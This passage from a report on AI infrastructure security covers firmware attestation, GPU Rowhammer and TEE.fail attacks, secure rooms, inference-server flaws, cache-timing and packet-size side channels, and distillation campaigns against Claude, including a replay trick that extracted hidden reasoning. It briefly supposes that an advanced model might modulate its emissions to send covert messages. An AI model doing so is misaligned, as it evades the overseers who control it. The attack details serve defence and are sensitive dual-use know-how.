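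Customers who rent a cluster still have to do their own share of the security work. Even if the provider partitions its fabric perfectly, a customer can put an open dashboard on the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that many exposed Ray servers belonged to start-ups, research laboratories and AI systems hosted in the cloud.

For a small company without a dedicated security team, renting from a large provider is probably safer, because the provider can employ specialists the company could not afford. The case for owning the cluster is stronger for a developer that fears a state or its own provider's staff. Ownership removes other tenants and lets the developer inspect every layer, but it only helps if the developer has enough people to do the inspecting. A developer that rents should ask who can log in to the hosts, how the provider clears accelerator memory, whether customers share a fabric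 partition and how quickly the provider fixes flaws in container software. The answers should be written into the contract.

### Skills for this work

An engineer who secures training clusters has to understand Linux, containers, at least one of the two schedulers, digital certificates and RDMA networks. Knowledge of ordinary cloud security covers much of this list, but rarely RDMA networks. The engineer also has to read training code well enough to see which files a job needs, and measure performance well enough to tell a slow security control from a failing network card. Otherwise researchers will blame slowdowns on security, and the engineer will have no evidence to answer them.

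The role also takes judgement under pressure. Suppose a flagship training run loses access to storage at three in the morning because its certificate failed to renew. A permanent key would get the run going again in minutes, but it would probably still be in the job's settings a year later. A good engineer will have prepared an emergency certificate that restores access and expires at noon.

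## Securing accelerators, firmware and buildings

The controls on a training cluster, from login to encrypted checkpoints, run in software that loads after the server has run several other programs to start up. An attacker who controls one of those programs can interfere with everything that loads later.

### The programs below the operating system

The baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on a server's main board, works even when the server is switched off. Guo and Tomlinson explain that it can change start-up settings, install firmware and control how the server boots, without the operating system. Administrators need this because they can't repair every machine in a large cluster in person. An attacker who gets into the controller gains the same powers. Researchers have found controllers that leak passwords, allow full remote access through insecure interfaces or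 provide a way into the server.

Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) firmware prepares the hardware and then loads the operating system. It is stored in a flash memory chip on the main board. Wiping or replacing a server's disks and reinstalling the operating system after an intrusion doesn't change the contents of this chip, so any malicious code there remains. At the next start, that code runs before the new operating system and can alter it as it loads. Some UEFI attacks instead keep their code in a start-up partition on the disk, and replacing the disk removes it.

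The firmware in network cards, storage controllers and accelerators has the same problem. According to Guo and Tomlinson, an attacker can plant UEFI code by taking over the management controller, as well as by renting a whole server.

### Controls on firmware

Management controllers should have a separate network, which administrators enter through one guarded machine. This requires an extra cable and switch port for each server. A common mistake is to let a controller share the server's ordinary network port. Another is to overlook the internal connection through which a server can usually reach its own controller. An intruder with administrator rights on one server could use that connection to reach its controller, and from there every other controller, unless the network blocks traffic between controllers. An engineer can test the separation by plugging a laptop into an ordinary cluster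 port and trying to reach a controller.

A thief could also use the management network to carry data out, so it needs limits on outbound traffic too. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy report that draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, lists management networks as one route by which stolen weights might leave.

Devices should install and run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the device also needs a version counter that can't go backwards. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to reject unsigned firmware even when an attacker controls the whole server.

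Signature checks block bad firmware, while measured boot records what actually ran. Before each program starts, the one before it calculates its hash and sends the result to a security chip. The chip doesn't simply store the hash. It combines it with the value it already holds:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

The final value therefore depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. Malicious code that starts late can add more hashes, but it can't erase the record of its own start or work backwards to a clean value. The first program must be unchangeable, because nothing has measured it.

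Engineers can check these values only against an inventory of each server's parts, firmware versions and expected hashes. Keeping the inventory current is most of the work. A cluster of 128 servers with ten of these parts each has 1,280 firmware versions to track, and every update changes some of them. Engineers should update a few machines first, then record and approve the new values before updating the rest. Otherwise routine updates will look like attacks, and staff will start to ignore the alarms.

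If a value is wrong and nobody can explain it, engineers should remove the server from the cluster. They can then rewrite the flash chip with an external tool or replace the board. They shouldn't rely on the server's own update program, because malicious firmware can report a successful update without installing anything.

### From attestation to decrypted weights

A developer can also make access to the weights depend on these measurements. This requires a root of trust, a hardware component that engineers assume is trustworthy and use to check everything that starts after it. In an accelerator, the root of trust holds a factory-installed private key that never leaves the chip. Attestation is evidence, signed with such a key, of what the hardware is and what software it is running. Confidential computing processes data in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator should not be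 able to read.

The three fit together when a job needs to load a model:

1. The key service, which holds the keys to the encrypted weights, sends the accelerator a random number.
2. The accelerator signs the number, its firmware measurements and a newly made public key. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.
3. The key service checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the manufacturer has not revoked the chip's certificate and that the firmware is on the approved list.
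4. The service encrypts the weights' key with the new public key, so only that accelerator can open it.
5. The accelerator blocks the rest of the server from its memory, copies in the encrypted weights and decrypts them there.
6. It encrypts any results before it lets the server read them.

The server's administrators then handle only encrypted files. Cloud companies can use the same sequence to keep customers' prompts private.

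Engineers should remove outdated firmware from the approved list. If last year's firmware is still listed, an attacker can downgrade a machine to a version with a known flaw and still receive the key. Engineers should test refusals as well as successes, by booting a machine with outdated firmware and checking that the key service refuses it and that someone gets an alert.

Attestation identifies the firmware but doesn't show that it is free of flaws. Approved programs can also leak confidential data. Thiergart and colleagues describe composition attacks, in which a compromised server runs several permitted operations in an order that sends the data out.

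Confidential computing slows some jobs much more than others. Most of the extra work comes from encrypting data as it enters and leaves the accelerator, while the calculations inside run on decrypted data. A job that loads a model once and then computes for hours should slow down only a little, but one that constantly exchanges small pieces of data with the server's processor could slow down a lot. The developer should time its own training and serving jobs with confidential computing on and off.

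### Changing a model by flipping bits

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge and arrange the bits in rows. If a program rapidly reads one row thousands of times, charge leaks from nearby rows and some of their bits flip. An attacker can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change data they don't have permission to access. Researchers first found it in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago.

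In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. They assumed that the attacker has an ordinary account and takes turns on the GPU with the victim, and that error correction is off, which is the default on this type of card. They hammered four banks of memory for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that would flip.

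Changing one bit can ruin a model because of how computers store numbers. A 16-bit weight has one bit for its sign, five for its exponent and ten for its digits. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. That value dominates the calculations that use it.

The team tried four of the eight bit flips on five image-recognition models, making 50 attempts with each and reporting the worst damage. Two of the flips changed the top exponent bit of a weight, and either one cut one model's accuracy from 80 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. The other two changed only a weight's digits and had almost no effect. The team didn't test a language model or a training run, though both store weights in similar formats.

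Nvidia confirmed the problem and recommends turning on error correction, which stores extra bits so the memory can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that error correction slowed machine-learning tests by 3 to 10 per cent. It also took up about 6.5 per cent of the memory, but these losses seemed acceptable for stopping the attack.

Error correction no longer stops attacks that flip bits in GPU memory. It still defeated GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, three later attacks that used flipped bits to take control of the GPU's host computer. In September 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported many more flips, achieved by reading the rows next to the target more often than the decoy rows that distract the memory's built-in defence. On an A6000, flips per gigabyte rose from 16 with GPUHammer to 758 with GDDRHammer and 114,488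 with GPUThor.

With so many bit flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. Across four GPU models, the team found 387 blocks with two flips, which error correction can detect but not repair, and two blocks with three, which it can miss. On an A6000 with error correction on, the team caused about one unrepairable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the GPU. The team also gained full control of the host in an attack that took less than two minutes, after about four days of preparation.

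The most serious version of this takeover works even when the host restricts which memory the GPU can reach, but it depended on a single block with three flips. The team reported the findings to Nvidia on 29 April 2026. Nvidia asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

Neither team produced bit flips on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, the type of memory in the H100s that trained Olmo 3. Nobody has shown that this attack works on a large training cluster. But the number of flips produced on one card rose about 7,000-fold in little more than a year, so a failed test with 2026 methods is weak evidence that a chip is immune.

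Operators of the affected GPUs should still turn on error correction and avoid sharing a card between unrelated users. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack, although Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Serving software can also hash the weights in memory periodically and reload them if they have changed.

### Reading memory traffic for under $1,000

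Unlike Rowhammer, which requires only a program on the machine, TEE.fail requires someone to open the server. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area that confidential computing uses.) Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed the attack in October 2025. The attacker fits an interposer between a memory module and its slot to record everything that passes between them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the off-the-shelf parts cost less than $1,000.

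*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains why encrypting memory traffic isn't enough. Current server processors encrypt memory using a fixed key and the data's address, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore tell when a value repeats and, if the data has few possible values, build a dictionary that maps ciphertexts back to those values. The researchers used this method to extract cryptographic keys from the protected environments of Intel and AMD server processors.

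Those keys include the ones that sign attestation reports. SecurityWeek notes that an attacker can also use them against Nvidia's confidential computing, which depends on a protected environment in the server's processor. An attacker with a stolen key can falsely claim that this environment is present. The signature would be valid, so the key service would release the decryption key for the weights.

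Neither processor maker plans a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not providing mitigations. The affected products include Intel's Xeon 6 server processors.

Both companies had already documented this limit, so they broke no promise. But it still matters a great deal to customers. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page describes the technology as a way to reduce the need to trust remote servers, and customers can't see who opens the servers they rent.

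A better design is possible but slower. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a later summary of the work, traces a shift from small protected areas on PC hardware to whole virtual machines on servers, with significant underlying changes. *TEE Anchor* adds that Intel's older version for PCs resisted this kind of attack by changing the encryption on every write, but Intel dropped it partly because of its performance. A fix requires new hardware, so *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for one in 2026 as unrealistic.

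RAND's weakest class of attacker could afford the equipment. Few amateurs get time alone with a laboratory's server, but they may not need it. An attacker could buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key at home and use that key to impersonate a genuine machine. A developer can prevent this by keeping a list of the chips in its own racks and refusing to release keys to any others, even if their signatures are valid. The list doesn't help if someone with access to a listed machine, such as a technician at a partner's data centre, tampers with it.

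Anthropic's critic had argued that a team with such access could probably extract the weights. TEE.fail gives the argument some support, although the researchers extracted keys from processors rather than a model from an accelerator.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how an attack using only software, without physical access, extracted a secret seed from AMD's older EPYC Milan server processors. AMD derives the keys that sign attestation reports from this seed, with a different key for each firmware version. An attacker who has the seed can sign a report that falsely shows the machine has the latest updates. Updating the firmware can't restore trust in a chip whose seed has leaked, so the developer should remove that chip from the approved list.

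### What Blackwell lacks

Thiergart and colleagues judged in March 2026 that commercial accelerators still fell short of SL5. Their example is Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which relies on the server's processor to isolate the accelerator's memory and verify its code. They want the accelerator to do both itself, so that an attacker who controls the server gains nothing. The TEE.fail keys show that a weakness in an Intel or AMD processor can weaken the protection of an Nvidia chip.

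They also want the links between accelerators encrypted, and protection against tampering wherever data are unencrypted. This includes the accelerator's memory and computing cores, because a chip can't ordinarily calculate with encrypted weights.

One alternative is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators that doesn't require users to trust the server's processor. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that operations run in an approved order, which blocks composition attacks. Ascend-CC shows that engineers can design such a system, but a laboratory can't order it for next year.

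A laboratory could also merge many small operations into a few large programs, leaving an attacker fewer pieces to rearrange, and verify that none of the programs leaks data. It could do this without the chip maker's help, but its engineers would have to rewrite and verify code that researchers change often. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either approach will work for ordinary training and research.

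### Counterfeit and tampered parts

All these checks depend on the hardware being genuine and unaltered. Someone who tampers with an accelerator during manufacture can add a backdoor that bypasses its other protections. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured, and say intense demand has shortened the time suppliers spend on each hardware generation. The IAPS report also warns about cables, cooling and power equipment, and describes parts made in China as an especially high risk, though not the only one.

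Buyers can start with the documents that Thiergart and colleagues ask for: an inventory of suppliers, lists of approved manufacturers, and contracts that pass security requirements on to subcontractors. Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for an attacker to guess which parts a laboratory will use, but this is hardly possible for the most advanced accelerators because so few companies make them.

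On delivery, staff should check seals and serial numbers, compare the firmware with the inventory and run the attestation sequence before the machine joins the cluster. Thiergart and colleagues also want laboratories to test a sample of accelerators by trying to read their protected memory from the server and load unsigned firmware onto them. For critical parts, they suggest X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis. These inspections are ongoing because replacements for failed hardware keep arriving.

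Inspecting a random sample of parts works better against counterfeiters than against spies. If 1 per cent of 10,000 parts are fake, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The chance falls to about 14 per cent if an intelligence service has altered only five of the 10,000, and inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration. Concealing the buyer's name and the destination of each shipment may work better against an intelligence service, because it needs to know which parts to alter.

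### Secure rooms

TEE.fail and most hardware tampering after delivery require physical access to the machine, so the building has to provide the protection that the chip makers exclude. The strictest public example is Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues adapt these rules for any area with a network path to protected AI models.

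| Part of the room | What the SL5 draft asks for |
|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling | A continuous barrier without gaps, including around pipes and ducts, that also blocks sound |
| Windows | None, or sealed and shielded ones where safety codes require them |
| Entrances | Two interlocking doors, login with several factors, and sensors that detect a second person slipping through |
| Alarms | Sensors at every entrance and motion detectors inside, with guards arriving within 5 minutes if material is in the open, or 15 if it is locked in approved containers |
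| Devices | No wireless equipment, cameras or microphones |
| People | At least two authorised people present at all times, and a continuous escort for everyone else |
| Cables leaving the room | Hardened conduits with alarms for all traffic from the weight enclaves, even when it is encrypted |

Under these rules, a technician who now replaces a failed accelerator alone would need a colleague, and a visiting specialist from the cooling company would need an escort. Because hardware fails daily, the extra staff time would add up.

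A government office normally approves such rooms, but at a private laboratory the company's own head of security would do it. Thiergart and colleagues are right to list this as an open question, because the head of security works for the company that wants the room to open on time. Approval from an outside inspector would be more convincing.

### Stray signals

A machine can leak data through stray signals, such as radio waves and slight changes in the power it draws as it computes. The IAPS report says current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against spies who measure these signals, and that secret chip designs make it difficult for independent researchers to check.

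The SL5 draft calls for radio shielding around the room. It also calls for equipment that smooths the power supply, so that nobody can read the machines' activity from the power line. Systems that process the most protected models also need shielded racks, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, across a wide range of frequencies. A further reason for the racks, according to Thiergart and colleagues, is that an advanced model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send messages.

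It is uncertain whether all this is necessary. RAND's experts disagreed widely about such attacks, and stealing terabytes of weights through faint radio signals would take a very long time. But an encryption key is only a few dozen bytes and can unlock the whole model, so shielding is most valuable around the machines that handle keys. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether a weaker specification would be enough for the racks.

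### Power and cooling

An attacker can stop a training run by switching off the cooling pumps, without attacking the computers themselves. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attacks on power and cooling systems can cut off service. They also mention that a hostile customer on shared hardware could run programs that strain the power supply or cooling.

Power and cooling controllers are small industrial computers that open valves, set pump speeds and operate circuit breakers. Many stay in place for decades and accept commands without verifying the sender. They need their own network, separate from the cluster and office networks. Equipment suppliers often want a permanent remote connection for maintenance. The operator should open the connection only for scheduled sessions and have an employee watch.

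The operator should also assume that an attacker may get through. Mechanical limit switches can shut down overheating equipment regardless of commands sent over the network. Independent thermometers help too, because an attacker who controls the cooling system can make its display look normal. If the two readings disagree, staff should rely on the thermometer and switch to manual control. They need to have practised this, because a dense rack can overheat within minutes.

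A thief may also target the power, cooling and fire protection systems, since their cables and pipes pass through the secure room's walls. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to isolate these systems when several secure areas share them.

### Ordering years ahead

Chip designers must include security features such as memory isolation before tapeout, the point at which the final design goes to the factory, because no one can add them to a finished chip. Thiergart and colleagues say these features take years to develop and that customers have to ask for them while the chip maker is still choosing the architecture. A laboratory that wants such chips by 2028 or 2029 therefore has to negotiate now, and they acknowledge in their draft that the chips may not be ready in time.

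Buildings are also hard to retrofit. Builders can install shielding cheaply while a wall is open, but adding it later means emptying a working data centre. The IAPS report argues that security is simpler and cheaper to build in from the start, and that companies are constructing data centres at an unprecedented rate. Any they finish without features such as shielding will be harder to protect.

The argument against ordering early is that nobody knows exactly what to order. The draft leaves open, among other things, how strong the shielding must be and whether weight enclaves need their own rack, room or building. A company that builds too soon could spend heavily on the wrong design. It also bears the whole cost, while competitors that wait can learn from its mistakes.

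In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a way to limit this risk. Nevo says that no existing site can both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against a leading state's highest-priority operations. The US government would first pay for small sites that run models but don't train them from scratch. Engineers could test the designs there, and the sites could house a model found, after training, to need strong protection. Full-scale centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

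It seems right to start with small sites, because a mistake in a pilot costs far less than one in a full data centre. However, a pilot for serving models wouldn't show whether training can run under the same rules, because training needs many more accelerators and much more traffic between them. Laboratories can make the cheaper choices now, such as leaving space for double doors and separate cable routes, and writing security features into their next chip contracts.

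### What these specialists must know

No single engineer covers all of this. Firmware specialists need to read start-up code, manage signing keys and recover a server whose flash chip they no longer trust. They also need to know how a cluster installs updates, or their inventory will be out of date within a week.

Chip security specialists need to understand processor design, memory and cryptography, and need experience attacking hardware in a laboratory. Much of their value comes from reading suppliers' security claims closely. For example, they need to notice when a supplier advertises "encrypted memory", which sounds like protection against an interposer, but excludes physical attacks in the small print.

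Facility specialists need to know the rules for secure rooms, radio shielding and industrial control systems, and how much heat a rack of accelerators produces. One hole drilled for a coolant pipe can ruin a wall's shielding, so the specialists have to review building work and test the room again afterwards.

The specialists who secure accelerators, firmware and buildings all need to take part in purchasing and construction meetings long before any equipment arrives. Once the company has ordered the chips and poured the concrete, they can do little more than list the missing protections.

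## Securing the systems that serve models

Unlike a training cluster, which can run for weeks without an internet connection, a serving system has to answer requests from strangers all day. Every machine that answers them needs readable weights in its memory, so serving more customers requires more machines and more copies of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem in their SL5 draft by keeping the best models off the internet, but a company that sells access to its best model can't do that.

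Such a company can still limit what reaches the machines that hold the weights by having other machines receive each question, check it and convert it to a list of token numbers. Software can check a length-limited list of whole numbers almost completely, which it can't do for a PDF file or a Python object.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an accountant asks a question about a 30-page contract. Her firm's software sends both to a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets programs use the model.

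The request first reaches the AI gateway. Guo and Tomlinson report that its main weaknesses are the same as those of older gateways: faulty authentication, poor records of which interfaces exist, and bad settings. For example, engineers may forget a test address that still reaches the model but bypasses newer checks. The operator should compile its list of addresses from the live network settings and close any that nobody claims. The gateway can also filter prompts for attacks, but attackers can reword a prompt, so no permission should depend on a prompt passing the filter.

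When an accountant asks a model about a contract, the service usually identifies the accountant's firm by a secret key, which contains no information about the accountant. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole companies' AI keys from those companies' software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A key should therefore work only from the firm's own network addresses, only for the models the firm needs, and only up to a daily spending limit. The service must also check that the accountant is allowed to see the contract. Guo and Tomlinson warn that AI can worsen a common API flaw in which a service returns any document whose number the user supplies, without checking who owns it.

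The server batches requests from many customers because reading the weights from memory takes about as long for one request as for several. A software bug could then send one customer's answer to another. The server should label each request with its customer and check the label before returning the answer. The operator can also send unique phrases from test accounts and raise an alarm if one appears in another account's answers. Usage limits should count tokens as well as requests, since one very long prompt can use as much computing time as hundreds of short ones.

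The inference server holds the weights, so it should have the fewest permissions. It needs access to the stored weights only while loading them and never needs to open a connection to the internet. Its answers should leave only through the gateway and count toward limits on outbound data, because an intruder could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text.

The key-value cache grows with each token the server processes. In a typical design, a model with about 32 billion weights needs roughly a quarter of a megabyte of cache per token, so a contract of 20,000 tokens would take up about five gigabytes. To free accelerator memory, operators often move caches to ordinary memory or disks, where a routine that deletes old conversations may miss them. Operators should encrypt these copies, tie each one to a customer and delete it after a fixed time.

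Finally, the system logs the request. Investigators need to find patterns that develop over months, but customers want their text deleted quickly. The operator can store the text separately from the request's metadata, such as the account, time, network address and token count. It might keep the metadata for a year and the text for a month, and require two-party authorization to read the text.

### The flaw that spread between inference servers

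A large model may need several accelerators or machines, so one program receives requests and passes work to other programs. In November 2025, Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reported that several widely used inference servers had the same flaw in the connection between these programs.

The servers passed messages with ZeroMQ, whose Python library has a function that unpacks each message with pickle, a format that can run code as it loads. The servers used this function on connections that didn't authenticate the sender. Anyone who could reach such a connection could run a program on a machine that held model weights and customers' prompts.

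| Project | Response by November 2025 | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a data-only format | Operators that have not updated |
| vLLM, an open-source server | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default | Operators that still run the old engine |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key | An intruder who obtains the key may still get through |
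| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data-only format | Operators that have not updated |
| SGLang, an open-source server | Made incomplete fixes | The flaw, at least in part |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research system | None | The flaw |

Changing the format is the better repair because it removes the flaw. Checking the sender helps against outsiders but helps less against an intruder who already controls one machine in the group.

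Oligo traces the spread of the vulnerability to copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed from both. Oligo gives no similar evidence for Nvidia's server, so the case for copying is weaker there. Programmers at different companies could have made the same mistake independently, because the library offered an easy-to-use function and its documentation rarely mentioned the danger.

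The number of servers at risk is also uncertain. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, but other software uses ZeroMQ too. The company demonstrated working attacks on the Nvidia and Modular servers but didn't report any by criminals. It sells a product that detects such attacks.

Copied code is harder to repair than a shared package, because a fix to the original doesn't reach the copies, and tools that check lists of installed packages won't detect them. Oligo also notes that a flaw missing from public databases can persist unnoticed, as with the incomplete fixes in SGLang. Even when a flaw is listed, its severity rating may not make clear how urgently to patch it. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. A team that treats only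 scores above 9 as urgent could justify patching that day or waiting, depending on which score it used.

When one inference server has a serious flaw, a security team should search the code of its other inference servers for the flawed function, without waiting for a separate warning. Comments such as "Adapted from vLLM" make this search much quicker, so developers should be encouraged to write them. The operator should restrict internal connections to the machines that need them, and test the restriction by trying to connect from another part of the network.

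### Shared caches and timing

Customers can also leak information to each other without any break-in. Guo and Tomlinson include side-channel attacks among the risks of shared AI hardware. A side channel reveals information through something other than the data itself, such as how long an operation takes.

Prompt caching can leak information between customers through response times. Many requests start with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions or a document that several people ask about. The server can keep the key-value cache for that text and reuse it when another request starts the same way, so the answer begins sooner. If customers share a cache, one of them can guess how another's request starts, submit that text, and time the response. A fast start suggests that somebody recently sent the same text.

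The size of the leak depends on the length of the reused text. If a server processes 10,000 prompt tokens a second, reusing the accountant's 20,000-token contract would save two seconds, which anyone would notice. Reusing 50 tokens would save five milliseconds, which normal variation in network delays could easily hide. The guess must also match from the first word, so freely written questions are fairly safe. A contract based on a standard template is more exposed, because an outsider who has the template may need to guess only the names and figures.

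Giving each customer a separate cache stops this leak between customers but uses more memory and computing time. If 1,000 customers each begin with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions, one shared copy takes about half a gigabyte at the rate above, while separate copies take about 500 gigabytes and the server does the initial calculation 1,000 times. A good compromise is to share only the instructions that the provider itself adds to every request. A fast start then reveals nothing, because everyone's request begins with that text.

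Random delays are a poor substitute because they remove much of the speed gained from caching, and an attacker with many guesses may be able to average them out. Some services also report how many tokens came from the cache so that customers can check their bills. If customers share a cache, that figure reveals whether a guess matched, even when responses are delayed.

An operator or a customer can use two accounts to test whether customers' caches are separate. The first account sends a long random text. The second sends the same text, then a new one of equal length. Over a few hundred repetitions with fresh texts, the second account's repeated texts should be processed no faster than its new ones. Firms that handle especially sensitive material may want separate caches for departments or individual employees, since a cache shared across the firm lets one employee test guesses about another's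 documents.

### Packet sizes and rhythm

Ordinary encryption hides the words of an answer from someone watching the network, but not their length. Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. If each piece contains one token, the size of each packet roughly follows the length of that token, and the gaps between packets show how quickly the model is working.

An observer, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi network, could record many conversations on known subjects, train a program to recognise their sequences of packet sizes and gaps, and apply it to other people's traffic. Recognising a subject is much easier than recovering the exact words, but the subject is what some users most need to hide.

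Even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many conversations when looking for a rare subject. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns the subject, and the detector finds every such conversation but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. About ten of every eleven conversations it flags would be about something else. A flag would be too unreliable to prove anything about one person, but a government looking for dissidents might find it good enough to choose whom to watch.

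The service can pad each packet to a standard size. If every token travelled in a 500-byte message, a 1,000-token answer would be half a megabyte, smaller than many photographs. Padding doesn't hide the timing of the packets, so the service should also send tokens in groups at regular intervals. At 50 tokens a second, groups of ten delay the text by up to a fifth of a second, which most readers would accept. Live speech or a program waiting for each word might need smaller groups.

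An observer can still see the total length of the answer unless the service pads that too. Sending the whole answer at once completely hides the timing of its parts, but the user may see an empty screen for half a minute. Providers could offer this as an option for sensitive work and use padding and grouping for everyone else.

### Distillation attacks

A distillation attacker needs only answers that any customer can buy, so the attack can succeed even when the controls on each request all work correctly. Distillation is a standard way to make small models from large ones, and developers routinely use it on their own models. Distillation attackers are accused of using someone else's model without permission, often through fake accounts.

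In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account over the whole period, so a limit on each account would hardly catch them. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give its complete reasoning. One such prompt looks like ordinary work, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

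The company's September report accused seven Chinese developers and gave much larger figures for some of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
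| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The other two were MiniMax, which Anthropic says ran a reselling service through a shell company, and SenseTime, which allegedly bought recorded conversations from data vendors. Anthropic can't detect such a sale by watching the buyer's accounts, because the buyer may not have any.

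At its peak, the alleged Alibaba campaign sent nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. A programmer using an AI agent could plausibly make that many requests. The resellers also mix this traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and one network had more than 20,000 accounts.

No single team can see the whole pattern. The security team knows about stolen keys and suspicious network addresses, the payments team sees cards that many accounts share, and the abuse team sees the prompts. Cloud companies that resell the model may hold the records of some accounts. Anthropic says it identified the February campaigns through network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. A developer should combine these records so that an investigator who finds one suspicious account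 can find the others linked to it.

The two teams also need each other to fix flaws. Claude reasons through a problem before it answers, and that reasoning is especially useful for training a rival. To protect it, Anthropic returned only a reference that its own system could later use to look up the full text. According to the September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references and submitted them in new sessions, where they got Claude to write out the reasoning. A security engineer would recognise this as a replay attack, in which someone reuses a valid credential where it shouldn't be accepted. The usual defence is to tie the credential to the account and session that received it. The abuse team is more likely to notice the strange prompts that exploit such a flaw.

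When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba allegedly switched its traffic to another group. Anthropic therefore tries to link accounts to an organisation and act against them together, but at the peak rate, each day of investigation would have allowed nearly three million more exchanges. Banning too quickly could lock out legitimate users, such as a university that sends thousands of similar prompts to test a model. Anthropic can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts, which gives honest customers a way to keep access.

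It also now shows summaries of Claude's reasoning, which are less useful for training. This also prevents honest customers from examining the full reasoning when an answer looks wrong.

### How far to trust the accusations

All the figures above come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Outsiders can't check its logs, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much a rival's model improved. Anthropic also asked Congress, in a June letter to two US senators, to close loopholes in controls on chip sales to China and to penalise developers responsible for distillation attacks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). In that letter, Anthropic reported 28.8 million Alibaba exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The September total covers a longer, overlapping period, so the two figures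 can't be added.

In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA made similar accusations, saying that Chinese developers had been extracting abilities from leading American models since at least late 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai did not immediately reply when the AP asked about this.

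China's commerce ministry called the agencies' accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The foreign ministry rejected Anthropic's September report as a distortion of facts and a smear, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」* (2026). In June, Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who saw the claims as an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. The state-run *Global Times*, which published the article, had received no reply from Alibaba.

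Distillation is a normal technique, as both the ministry and Anthropic say, but that doesn't rebut the allegation about fake accounts, which matters most to a security team. The detailed descriptions of accounts and methods make large-scale unauthorised collection likely, though the exact totals and the identities of those responsible are less certain.

Sharing records between companies would help, since one reseller may use several developers' models. Music Business Worldwide notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to exchange information about distillation attempts, but Anthropic believes that US competition law makes this harder. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can win against distillers. A developer can still aim to make a useful collection of model outputs slower and more expensive to gather, even if it can't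 stop every buyer.

### Trust between customer, model owner and operator

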